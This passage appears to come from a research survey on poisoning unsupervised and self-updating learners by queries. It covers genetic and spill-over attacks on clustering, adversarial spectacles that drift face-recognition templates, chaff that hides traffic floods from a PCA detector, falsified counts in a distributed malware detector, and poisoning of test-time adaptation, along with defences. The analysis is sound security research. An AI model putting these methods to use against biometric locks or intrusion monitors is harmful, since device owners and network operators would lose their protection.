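The theorem therefore sets no limit on the waiting time. If further progress required new values for five particular entries at once, a mutation rate of 5% would mutate all five in about one of every 3.2 million generations, and the new values might still be wrong. Selection also favors good candidates only mildly. If the objective runs from 0 to 1, the best candidate is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the worst. With the shortcut, the guarantee covers only changes in the chosen direction, and the best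 of those may be worse than the best overall.

The case for 110 queries is thus experimental. In a test on clothing images with one fixed limit on the changes, the objective levelled off after relatively few queries. It levelled off more slowly for k-means than for spectral clustering, which groups samples by their links in a network of similarities.

### What the attack achieved

The experiments used three datasets:

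- 1,600 small images of ankle boots and shirts, from the FashionMNIST collection
- 1,600 photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, from CIFAR-10
- 1,400 newsgroup posts about baseball or gun politics, from 20 Newsgroups

On the images, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo attacked k-means, spectral clustering and Ward's method, a form of linkage that merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances within clusters. On the posts, they attacked two ensembles, which run k-means or spectral clustering several times and keep the best result. The clusters got worse in every case as the alterations grew. Spectral clustering did worse than k-means on both sets of images, even though it is more elaborate.

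These results are weaker evidence of poisoning by queries than they appear, because AMI counts the images that the attacker altered along with the rest. On the clothing images, the attacker altered between 1% and 60% of the victim cluster. Suppose the algorithm at first separates 800 boots from 800 shirts perfectly, and 480 altered boots then join the shirts. AMI falls from 1 to about 0.24, although no unaltered image has changed cluster. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from disguising samples, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

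In another experiment, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo tested five classifiers, already trained on labelled clothing images, on images altered to fool k-means. The classifiers also made more mistakes on the altered images, as one would expect if the altered boots simply looked more like shirts.

The test with surrogate data is the most relevant to whether an outsider could do this. The researchers drew two random samples of 1,600 boots and shirts, designed the poison on one and tested it on the other. The poison still damaged the clusters, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data. But both samples came from the same two categories of one tidy dataset, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could get the poison into the victim's dataset.

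### Altering one sample to move others

A cleaner test of poisoning is to alter a single sample and count the others that change cluster, which Chhabra and colleagues call spill-over samples. Their attacker takes the member of one cluster nearest to the centre of the other and alters it to change the clusters as much as possible. To avoid suspicion, the altered sample must not stand out more than the most unusual tenth of the data.

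They prove that in k-means, moving one sample can change the cluster of another sample that the attacker hasn't touched. If the attacker moves a sample from the side of cluster A nearest cluster B to the centre of B, the centre of B stays where it was. The centre of A moves away from B, because A has lost a member on the side facing B. The border between the clusters therefore moves towards A, and an untouched sample in A near the border may end up in B.

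Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo ran their genetic attack on the same tasks, also altering only one sample. The table shows the results for Ward's method on 400 handwritten digits from MNIST, each an image of 784 pixels. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel value. The figures for the genetic attack are averages over 20 runs of 150 queries each.

| Digits | Attack | Pixels changed | Size of change | Images that changed cluster |
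|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | Spill-over | 152 | 585 | 11 |
| 4 and 1 | Spill-over, valid pixel values only | 151 | 463 | 9 |
| 4 and 1 | Genetic, same limit per pixel | 75 | 783 | 12.0 |
| 4 and 1 | Genetic, half the limit | 117 | 528 | 9.1 |
| 3 and 2 | Spill-over | 413 | 873 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | Genetic, same limit per pixel | 30 | 479 | 12.0 |

On the digits 4 and 1, neither attack is clearly better. The genetic attack changed half as many pixels but changed them more. It moved 12 images on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between runs. The original spill-over attack moved 11 images, or nine after a correction for pixel values that no real image can have. On 3 and 2, the genetic attack was far more effective. This is a little surprising, because Chhabra and colleagues had tried genetic algorithms and got much better results from a method that fits a smooth surface to the scores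 so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

Either way, this is poisoning at a very low rate. Changing one image in 400, or 0.25% of the data, moved about ten unaltered images to different clusters.

K-means was less affected. Altering one sample changed the clusters of two out of 140 wheat seeds in one dataset and five out of 400 recordings of hand positions in another, counting the altered sample. Ward's method never undoes a merger, so one altered sample can change all later mergers, which may explain the difference. But the two methods were tested on different datasets, and all the tasks involved only two clusters.

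### Deep clustering and a commercial face service

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked neural networks that cluster images. They trained a second network, called a generator, to add faint noise to any image so that the victim's cluster probabilities changed as much as possible. A third network kept the noisy images looking ordinary. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim uses, but knows the victim's dataset and sees the probability the model assigns to each cluster.

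The attack succeeded against all six models tested, on three image datasets. On one dataset, STL-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 94% to 16%. The accuracy of a model trained to resist adversarial inputs fell from 87% to 30%.

The attacker made between 2,150 and 11,360 queries, which Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra describe as quite minimal. But each query was a batch of 256 images, so the attacker submitted about 550,000 to 2.9 million images, counting repeats. Once trained, the generator can disguise new images of the same kind without further queries.

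This is evasion because the models were frozen. The researchers also contrast their attack with earlier ones, in which the algorithm reclusters the poisoned data.

Their attack on Face++, a commercial service that sorts the photographs in an album by person, is harder to classify. The service returns only the groups, without probabilities, so the researchers trained their own clustering network on the same collection of faces and designed the noise to fool that network. They then uploaded albums of 280 photographs, ten each of 28 people, and scored the groups against the people's true identities with a measure similar to AMI but without the correction for chance. Over ten random selections of photographs, the average score fell from 0.97 to 0.62.

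Biggio and colleagues argue that clustering has no separate test phase, so anyone who manipulates the input also manipulates the data the algorithm learns from. On that view, an altered photograph in an album could be poison, because it might change how Face++ groups the others. But in the Face++ experiment, the researchers altered all 280 photographs, so they couldn't check whether unaltered ones were grouped wrongly, and they didn't test whether one customer's album affects another's. The result is therefore evidence of evasion only. Altering five photographs and checking the other 275 would have tested for poisoning.

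The experiment also used queries to Face++ only to deliver the noise and measure its effect, not to design it. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an attacker could improve an attack by querying the service repeatedly.

### Who could send these queries

In the genetic attack, the attacker submits the complete dataset 110 times with different alterations, and the service clusters it from scratch each time. The attacker uses these queries to probe the service, and only the final version of the altered samples is the poison.

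A public clustering service might well accept such queries, but the attacker would be clustering their own data. To harm anyone else, they would have to get the altered samples into that person's dataset. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of AnDarwin, a tool that clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones. A developer who had copied an app could keep uploading new versions and see which cluster each one was put in. For the attack to work as in the experiments, the tool would have to show the developer how it had grouped all the other apps, cluster everything again after each upload, and delete the previous version. The developer would also need the data on all the other apps, or similar data to practise on.

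If the service instead kept every version, the failed attempts would accumulate in its data. They might help the attacker, since a hundred near-copies carry more weight than one sample, or they might interfere with the attack by changing the clusters in unintended ways. None of these experiments tested this case, although it fits the claim about repeated queries most directly.

The experiments also change features, whereas a real attacker would have to change the objects themselves. In the clothing images, the features are the pixels, so the attacker can make the altered image. For the newsgroup posts, the features are 80 numbers that summarise the words in each post. The attack changes those numbers directly, but a real attacker would have to write a post that produced them. For the photographs, the features come from a neural network, and Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo reconstructed some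 images to match the altered features, as an illustration.

Chhabra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a spill-over attack still works if the attacker designs it with a distance measure slightly different from the one the clustering algorithm uses. They also suggest that an attacker could learn the algorithm's measure by observing the clusters.

### The cost of clustering again and again

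Reclustering the whole dataset for every query is particularly slow for density-based methods such as HDBSCAN\*, which look for dense regions separated by sparse ones. In the worst case, their running time can grow with the square of the number of samples.

In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) present an attack of the same name that saves time by clustering the clean part of the data only once. In each of its 110 rounds, it adds only the poisoned samples to the saved result, using a faster algorithm that approximates HDBSCAN\*. Sonic did about as much damage as the ordinary genetic attack. With 1% of the data poisoned, it ran 27 times as fast on 4,000 MNIST images and 84 times as fast on a larger set from CIFAR-10. With 10% poisoned, it ran 8 to 10 times as fast on MNIST and 22 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

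In return for this speed, Sonic assumes that the attacker knows the target algorithm's internal workings, which the earlier attack did not assume. The attacker also needs all the clean data to cluster it in advance. Someone with both can run the whole search on their own computer without querying the victim. Sonic is therefore useful to developers testing their own systems, but it doesn't help an attacker who can only query the service. The 2026 version of *Sonic* keeps the same assumption and timings, and both versions call the attack black-box despite that assumption.

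That attacker must still make all the queries, within whatever limits the service imposes. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra restricted their albums to 280 photographs because Face++ limits the rate of requests and uploads take time. An attacker who had to upload such an album again for each of 110 queries would send 30,800 photographs.

An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can still try a transfer attack, using a different algorithm as the surrogate. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019), an early paper by the spill-over researchers, included a simple study of how attacks transfer among four clustering algorithms.

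Villani and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on the target algorithm. In one test, they slightly altered 1% of the samples and compared the clusters before and after. AMI fell to 0.15 for HDBSCAN\* and to 0.04 for single linkage, but stayed at 0.99 or above for Ward's method, average linkage and complete linkage, which judges two groups by their most distant members. This fits the idea of bridges, since a few points in a gap can link two groups for an algorithm that looks for close neighbours but hardly affect one that considers whole groups. When the attacker altered 10% of the samples more strongly, AMI fell to 0.69 for each of the three more robust methods.

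More recent attacks on clustering have also moved towards neural networks. The 2026 version of *Sonic* mentions one by Zhang and Tang, who poison deep clustering models by exploiting the features those models rely on most consistently. In another, a backdoor attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker designs the poison on a surrogate model without querying the victim.

### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

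An attacker who refines a sample step by step sends many very similar queries. Stateful defences store past queries to detect this. Ali, Azad and colleagues evaluated three recent ones in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The first converts each image to a list of numbers and raises an alarm if the list is too close to a stored one. The second checks the differences between consecutive queries for patterns that suggest an attack, and the third links similar queries into networks and searches those for signs of one.

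All three defences protect image classifiers, and Ali and colleagues did not test them on clustering. They found that attackers could still get past the defences, despite earlier reports of complete robustness, and that adding random changes to the inputs made the defences stronger.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra tested a detector against a clustering attack, but the detector examined each image separately and ignored the order and number of queries. It caught an average of 12% to 19% of the altered images, depending on the image dataset.

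A stateful defence may not suit a clustering service. It should easily spot the genetic attack, whose 110 datasets are almost identical. But a customer who adds a few photographs to an album and sorts it again also sends nearly the same data each time, so a detector that flagged repetition would raise many false alarms. It would also miss an attacker who designed the poison elsewhere on similar data, as in the surrogate-data test, and submitted only the finished samples.

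## Experiments on anomaly detectors and biometric systems that update themselves

Many of the clustering attacks required the attacker to submit a whole dataset repeatedly. Poisoning is simpler when a system adds ordinary inputs to its own data, because every accepted query becomes training data. A phone that recognises its owner's face, for instance, may store new images so that it keeps working as the owner ages or grows a beard. Like Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, the phone accepts an input that is close enough to its stored data and adds it, which shifts the region it will accept next time.

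Suppose ten stored samples of the owner all have the value 0, the system accepts anything within 1 of their average, and the attacker's own value is 1.5. The attacker presents a disguised sample at 1, which the system accepts and stores. The average rises to 0.09, so the next disguised sample can be at 1.09. After seven such samples the average passes 0.5, and the system accepts the attacker without a disguise. If the system instead measures the distance to the nearest stored sample, it accepts anything up to 2 after a single disguised sample at 1, so the attacker no longer needs a disguise.

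### Poisoning a face template

In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic simulated this attack on face recognition. Developers train a neural network, the encoder, on labelled faces and then freeze it. The device stores the encoder's outputs for the owner's photographs as a template, and only this template changes with use. Nobody labels the new images, so the updating is unsupervised even though the encoder's training was supervised.

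The attacker can stand in front of the camera but cannot submit digital files or edit the template. They have one photograph of the owner that the device would accept, and they don't know which images the device has stored. In the white-box version, they also know the network, the matching rule and the threshold.

The attacker's disguise is a pair of spectacles with a coloured pattern on the frame. A computer first adjusts the pattern until the spectacles make no difference to the network's output for the attacker's face. It then follows the network's gradient to change the pattern step by step, until the output resembles the one for the owner's face. The attacker saves the pattern at every step and wants the earliest one that the device will accept.

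To guess which pair that is, the attacker first runs the attack on other people, using templates made from public photographs, and records how far along the series the accepted samples were and how close they came to the known photograph. These probing queries need access to a system like the victim's. After practice on ten attacker-victim pairs, the victim's device accepted about 80% of the samples chosen this way. After a rejection, the attacker moves further along the series and tries again.

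Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, with ten photographs in each template. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without the spectacles. The ranges below cover three face-recognition networks, and the totals include failed attempts.

| How the system matches a face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
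|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Same, favouring recent samples | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Same, favouring recent samples | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Learned boundary around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Same, favouring recent samples | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The gap between the average and the nearest sample matches the toy example. The high success rates after ten attempts also show how close together these networks place faces. Ten poison samples can move the average of a ten-sample template by at most about 0.67 of the acceptance radius, so most attackers must have started only a little way outside that radius.

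The owner would probably not notice the attack, because the device still accepted the owner and rejected other strangers almost as reliably as before. In earlier work on smaller templates that discarded old samples, the attack soon locked the owner out.

The attack works much less well when the attacker does not know the network. When the attacker designed the spectacles on a surrogate network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%, depending on the networks and the matching rule. In 85% of pairs, the attacker never produced a disguise that the system accepted. In only 2%, the system accepted some disguises but still rejected the attacker's own face after ten attempts. Not knowing the network therefore made it harder to get a first disguise accepted, but had little effect on the poisoning that followed. Even this attacker had practised on the target system to learn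 what it would accept.

The experiments used stored photographs, with the spectacles drawn on by computer. A real attacker would have to make and wear a new pair for each step, under changing light, and might have few chances. Apple's Face ID, for example, requires a passcode after five failed attempts. The networks also date from the 2010s, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. A better network might place strangers' faces further from the owner's, but the device would still need a rule for choosing which new images to learn from.

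### Detecting updates that all point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues' defence uses the fact that the attacker always pulls the template in one direction. For each update, the system calculates the difference Δ between the template's centre and the new sample, and then compares consecutive differences:

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| |Δ₂|)

The result is 1 if both updates point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. A high value suggests poisoning, but a new beard can also make several updates point the same way. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested the detector on more than 1.1 million genuine updates that involved ageing, facial hair, glasses or a turned head.

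The detector's equal error rate was 5% to 8% overall, depending on the network, and 11% to 15% for owners wearing glasses or sunglasses. This is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses poison as often as it flags genuine updates. At that setting, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks on the average-based rule at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs.

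Detection at the second attempt is early enough if the template uses an average. But if the system compares faces with the nearest sample, the attacker may get in after one attempt, before there are two directions to compare. The test also used uninterrupted runs of poisoned samples. An owner who unlocked the phone between the attacker's attempts would interrupt the run, and an attacker could do the same by deliberately varying the direction.

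### Hiding a flood from a traffic monitor

An attacker doesn't need to see a detector's output to poison it if the detector learns from all the traffic on a network. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that an internet provider might use to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Every five minutes, the detector receives the volume of traffic on each link of the network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which those volumes vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions account for most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of each measurement that lies along these directions and raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large.

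The attacker poisons the detector by sending extra traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood. If the chaff varies enough, PCA treats that variation as normal and turns one of its directions towards the route. If a flood of size δ makes an angle φ with the normal directions, it contributes

δ² sin² φ

to the squared residual. At 90 degrees the whole flood counts. At 30 degrees only a quarter of the squared size does, so the attacker can send a flood twice as large for the same residual.

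Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers, all of whom know that the provider uses PCA. The least informed adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The second knows the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters, perhaps because they have taken over a router there. If the volume y is above the average α, this attacker adds (y − α) raised to a power θ, which sets the strength of the attack. The timing helps because the variance of traffic plus chaff is

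Var(y) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(y, c)

where c is the chaff. Random chaff has no covariance with the traffic, so the last term is zero on average. Chaff that arrives at busy moments makes it positive. The third attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method.

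The experiments used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a US research network, and simulated a flood on each of its 144 routes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After a week in which chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% when the second attacker sent the chaff and 38% when the third did. The random attacker was the least effective. With 20% chaff from the second attacker, the detector was little better than guessing.

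### Poisoning over several weeks

The provider retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. In Rubinstein and colleagues' Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The current model lets most of the chaff through, so it stays in the training data, and the next model lets through more.

When the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff in the slower attacks. In the fastest attack it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month.

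Three weeks of 5% growth add up to almost 16%, not far below the 18% the attacker needed for the same success rate in a single week. Spreading the attack over several weeks therefore seems to help the attacker more by avoiding a conspicuous jump than by reducing the traffic needed, although the two experiments used different data. Rubinstein and colleagues ran the slow attack on artificial traffic whose pattern stayed the same from week to week, because the real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently. An operator whose traffic changes that much would have trouble telling slow poisoning from ordinary change, but might also find the detector of little use even without an attack.

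ANTIDOTE, the defence that gives the paper its name, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. For the volumes 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.6. If chaff raises the last volume to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40 but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest. It also sets the alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme residuals than the normal distribution does.

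ANTIDOTE performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean traffic and protected nearly every route under attack. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, plotted detections against false alarms and found that 10% chaff from the second attacker made PCA significantly worse but ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, found that simply keeping more principal components gave no useful protection. ANTIDOTE reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker who adds chaff to enough of the measurements can also move a median.

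### One compromised computer among 247

In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) attacked a detector that many computers train together. The study, hosted by the security company WithSecure, was part of SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI. The detector detects unusual cases of one program starting another. For example, Word rarely opens a command prompt, and when it does, the cause may be a malicious email attachment.

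Each computer counts how often each program started another over 24 hours and sends a table of these counts to a central server. The server adds the tables and returns the totals to every computer. The detector scores each pair of programs by comparing how often it occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Suppose Word starts 10,000 of a million programs, and 20,000 of the million are command prompts. By chance, Word would start a command prompt 200 times, so if it happens only once, the pair gets a very low score. The detector sorts scores into categories from 1, for ordinary pairs, to 90, for the most suspicious.

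The attacker controls one of 247 computers and can edit the table it sends. This is more than query access, because an ordinary user could only start programs and let the software count them. The server also sends the combined table to every computer, so the attacker can calculate what to add and has to guess only how the other computers' counts will change by the next day.

The simplest attack raised the count of the pair that the attacker intended to use. Adding exactly the calculated number of false launches worked about half the time, and adding 20% more to allow for the other computers' new data worked in every case tested. Some pairs needed only a few hundred or a few thousand false launches, while an average computer reports about 91,000 launches a day. Another attack submitted negative counts and often worked, but the server could block it by rejecting impossible numbers.

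The third attack adds many other rare pairs and leaves the chosen pair unchanged. The detector sets its category borders by rank, so a fixed share of launches always falls in each category. When other launches fill the lowest ranks, the chosen pair looks less unusual. In one test, 9,047 false launches, or 0.04% of the total, moved a pair from category 50 to category 30. In another, about 345,000, or 1.5%, moved a pair from category 40 to category 10.

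Each of these attacks needed only one update. The server had no acceptance test, so the attacker could make the whole change at once instead of gradually.

### Which safeguards stop the drift

An acceptance threshold prevents such a jump and forces the attacker to take small steps. It stopped most of the attackers who didn't know the face-recognition network, but few of those who did. Operators could set a stricter threshold for learning from an image than for unlocking the device. If the radius for learning were half as large, ten poison samples could move an average only half as far. But Lovisotto and colleagues note that current systems generally use the same threshold for both, so that templates keep up with real changes in appearance.

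Slower updates delay poisoning but don't limit how far it can eventually go. In the face experiments, favouring recent samples raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from at most 20% to at least 55% for the average-based rule, so giving old samples their full weight helps defend the system. Weekly retraining did not stop the Boiling Frog attack, because poisoned data that one model failed to detect was used to train the next.

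Kloft and Laskov proved that capping one source's share of the inputs limits the drift of a simple detector while honest inputs keep arriving. That condition fails on a stolen phone, because the person holding it supplies all of its inputs. For the distributed detector, Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended a cap that gave every computer's table the same total weight. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, reports that this did not work in the team's later tests with 3,149 tables. At most five honest computers reported any given pair under attack, so one dishonest computer could dominate the count for that pair while contributing a tiny share of the whole. A cap needs to limit the attacker's share of the evidence on the point in question, which is much harder to control.

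The team also tried taking the median of the reported counts, or discarding the largest half. Both methods stopped a single attacker from raising a pair's count. Five attackers working together defeated them for four of the five pairs tested, and ten attackers, about 0.3% of the total, defeated them for all five. Neither method reliably stopped the attack that adds unrelated rare pairs. Both also distorted the model so much that some suspicious pairs could end up in the most ordinary category, as an attacker would want.

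Screening each table before adding it to the total worked better. The team described each table by 18 numbers, such as the share of its launches that fell in each suspicious category, and trained a separate detector on the values in honest tables. The detector caught all 1,000 poisoned tables in tests of both remaining attacks. When the team spread an attack over 50 computers, it missed at most one of them. In a three-month trial on a live system receiving more than 40,000 tables a day, the detector discarded between 0.05% and 0.2% of them. No attacks took place during the trial, so it measured only the false-alarm rate. The team did not test an attacker who knew the 18 numbers and designed poisoned tables to keep them normal.

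The team left the screening detector unchanged for the three months while the main model retrained every day, so an attacker could not gradually make the detector more permissive by submitting inputs that it accepted. In the face and traffic systems, the same model screens inputs and learns from the ones it accepts, so small shifts add up.

Another way to break the loop is to require separate proof of the user's identity. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Microsoft's Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before it updates a face template. The PIN or password acts as a label, confirming that the new image shows the owner. Face ID learns from a rejected face if the correct passcode promptly follows, but it also learns from accepted faces without asking for a passcode. Updating without a label is more convenient for the user, but it gives an attacker a way to poison the template.

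Other defences monitor the effects of poisoning. In Kloft and Laskov's defence, the operator suspends learning when false alarms rise, but the face attack hardly increased the number of times the device rejected its owner. An earlier biometric defence restores the old template if a run of updates moves its centre too far too quickly. Lovisotto and colleagues object that growing a moustache can cause the same shift, so the defence would also block genuine updates.

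Malware detectors also go out of date, because malware changes constantly. Some operators use a second learned model, a drift detector, to recognise when this has happened. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine evasion and poisoning attacks on drift detectors, alone and in combination with malware classifiers. They point out that the two kinds of model have different purposes and designs, so known attacks on classifiers do not establish how well drift detectors would resist attack.

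## Experiments on models that adapt to unlabelled test inputs

Image classifiers, like malware detectors, can go out of date, for instance when the weather or the camera changes. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 93% of new photographs correctly, but only 65% of foggy versions and 19% of low-contrast ones.

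Test-time adaptation can recover much of that accuracy. The developer trains the classifier with labels, and after deployment the classifier keeps adjusting to users' unlabelled inputs. After adapting to 8,000 low-contrast photographs, the network classified 84% of other low-contrast photographs correctly.

Models that adapt to unlabelled test inputs learn from every query, so an attacker needs no other access. Only the updates are unsupervised, so a successful attack shows that queries can corrupt learning from unlabelled inputs, but not that they would corrupt a model that had never had labels. Any lasting damage must come from the unlabelled updates, because nothing else changes the network. Each input also has a correct class, which makes damage easier to measure than in clustering. None of the experiments includes a network that updates itself on labelled inputs, so they cannot show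 whether labels would have helped.

### How TENT adapts

One widely used method is TENT, short for test entropy minimisation. It works on the normalisation layers found in many image networks, which put the numbers passing through the network on a common scale. Such a layer turns an incoming value x into

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

In an ordinary network, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the values seen in training, and the network learns γ and β along with its other parameters. TENT replaces μ and σ with the average and standard deviation of the current batch of inputs. It then adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident, without changing the other parameters.

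TENT measures confidence by entropy. If the network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. A prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. TENT averages H over the batch and changes γ and β slightly to lower the average. For the 60% cat prediction, this usually raises the probability of cat, even if the picture shows a dog. The method therefore depends on the network's initial predictions being mostly right.

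An attacker can interfere with either step. Suppose a classifier has one such layer, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and labels an image a dog when the output is positive and a cat when it is negative. If a batch contains two cats with values of 1 and 2 and two dogs with values of 8 and 9, the average is 5 and the classifier labels all four correctly. If an attacker adds an image with a value of 30, the average rises to 10 and the classifier labels both dogs as cats. The next batch has its own average, so the attacker's image doesn't affect it.

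Changes to β last longer. Suppose the attacker fills a batch with five images whose normalised values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. If the output s is the log-odds that the image shows a dog, and p is the corresponding probability, lowering the entropy moves β by the learning rate times the average of

s p(1 − p)

which is about 0.052 here. The four hesitant dogs together push harder than the one confident cat. Repeating the batch raises β further, and the classifier starts to call borderline cats dogs even in batches that contain no poison.

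### Poisoning without seeing any outputs

Cong and colleagues assume an attacker who can upload images to the system but does not know the network's design or weights. The attacker does know which adaptation method the system uses and has images similar to its training data. The attack doesn't use the system's answers, so its queries serve only as data for the model to adapt to. Few attacks on any kind of learner assume so little access.

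The researchers attacked four methods, with poison suited to each:

- TTT, or test-time training, gives the network a second task, which is to tell whether an image is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In use, it updates the part of the network that both tasks share by training on rotated copies of each input. The attacker adds noise that makes a surrogate network fail at this task.
- DUA, or dynamic unsupervised adaptation, updates only the stored averages and standard deviations in the normalisation layers. Random noise on an image is enough to distort them, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate.
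- TENT and RPL, or robust pseudo-labelling, both adjust γ and β, but RPL uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong guesses. For both, the attacker designs noise that makes a surrogate as uncertain as possible.

The surrogates were trained on different photographs than the target was, and for TENT and RPL they also had a different design. The noise could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range.

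Ten poisoned images reduced the accuracy of a larger network using DUA, trained on 100 categories, from 76.2% to 41.8% on clean photographs. DUA's update rule helps explain why so few were enough. Each new image's average replaces a fraction of each stored average, starting at about 10% and shrinking towards 0.5%. With the experiment's settings, the first ten images replace about 55% of each original average.

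Cong and colleagues judge TTT the easiest of the four to attack, because it updates all the layers that extract features from an image, while the others change only the normalisation layers. On photographs with a glass-like blur, the network was 61.9% accurate before adapting, 30.9% after 50 poisoned images and 27.0% after 100. TENT and RPL lost less accuracy, although they received far more poisoned images. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images each, TENT lost 12.5 percentage points on foggy photographs and 15.2 on low-contrast ones, while RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1.

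Cong and colleagues measured these losses on a separate set of 1,000 unpoisoned images, so the damage outlasted the attacker's inputs, unlike the shifted batch average in the toy example. On this evidence, an attacker can poison learning from unlabelled inputs just by sending queries, at least when the learner started as a supervised classifier.

All those inputs were poisoned, which would be unusual on a busy service. When each batch sent to TENT had a 20% chance of being poisoned, the network lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the type of image. TTT's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 93.4% to 88.5% when 50 images in a stream of 100 were poisoned, and to 86.6% when 80 were.

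### Recovery and the first defences

Unpoisoned inputs can repair the damage. After 50 poisoned images and then 500 unpoisoned ones, DUA was 66.6% accurate on blurred photographs. After 500 poisoned images and then 500 unpoisoned ones, it was 66.2% accurate, so ten times as much poison made almost no difference. Even at the minimum rate of 0.5% per image, 500 images replace about 92% of a stored average.

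When the order was reversed, with 500 honest images followed by 500 poisoned ones, accuracy was only 44.4%. Honest use beforehand also did little to protect TTT. Adapting to 5,000 honest images raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then lowered it by 22.6. An attacker has to keep sending poisoned images to do lasting damage, but may not need many to make the system fail at a particular moment. Cong and colleagues accept that recovery is inevitable with their attacks and leave irreversible damage to future work.

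Three of the four defences tested on TTT failed to stop the decline: reducing the number of colours, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding them. Adversarial training, in which the developer includes images with the attacker's kind of noise in the original training, did stop it. However, it also made the network less accurate, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

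### How much depends on the attacker's access

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving attackers too much access. One such study is *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), in which the attacker hides a few malicious images, for example 5% of a batch, among those of other users. This attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other users' images, neither of which a cloud service would normally reveal. Su and colleagues add that the malicious images may be tailored to the other images in one batch, in which case they corrupt the batch average more than the model.

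Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues' attacker sends all the poison before any honest users arrive. This is only partly fair, because Cong and colleagues tested mixed streams too. Su and colleagues' own attacker has more access in other ways, since it knows the model's design and initial weights, which is plausible if the service started from a public model, and sees the probabilities the service returns for each query.

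The attack uses those answers in an unusual way. To fool a frozen classifier, an attacker can send slightly different versions of an image over and over and watch the answers. Here every query changes the classifier, so the answers soon describe a model that no longer exists. Su and colleagues' attacker therefore refines the poison on a surrogate, which starts as a copy of the initial model:

1. The attacker adjusts the noise on a batch of images in 40 steps, using only the surrogate.
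2. The attacker sends the finished batch to the service once.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate to give the same probabilities as the service did, then prepares the next batch.

Each query therefore poisons the service and shows the attacker how the service has changed. This is about the closest match in the literature to poisoning by repeated adversarial queries.

In one version of the attack on TENT, the error rate for honest users was 37% when the attacker designed all the poison on the initial model and 74% when the attacker used the feedback to keep updating the surrogate. Direct access to the live weights did not raise the error rate further. The best attack that used only the initial model reached 63%, so the gain over that attack was smaller.

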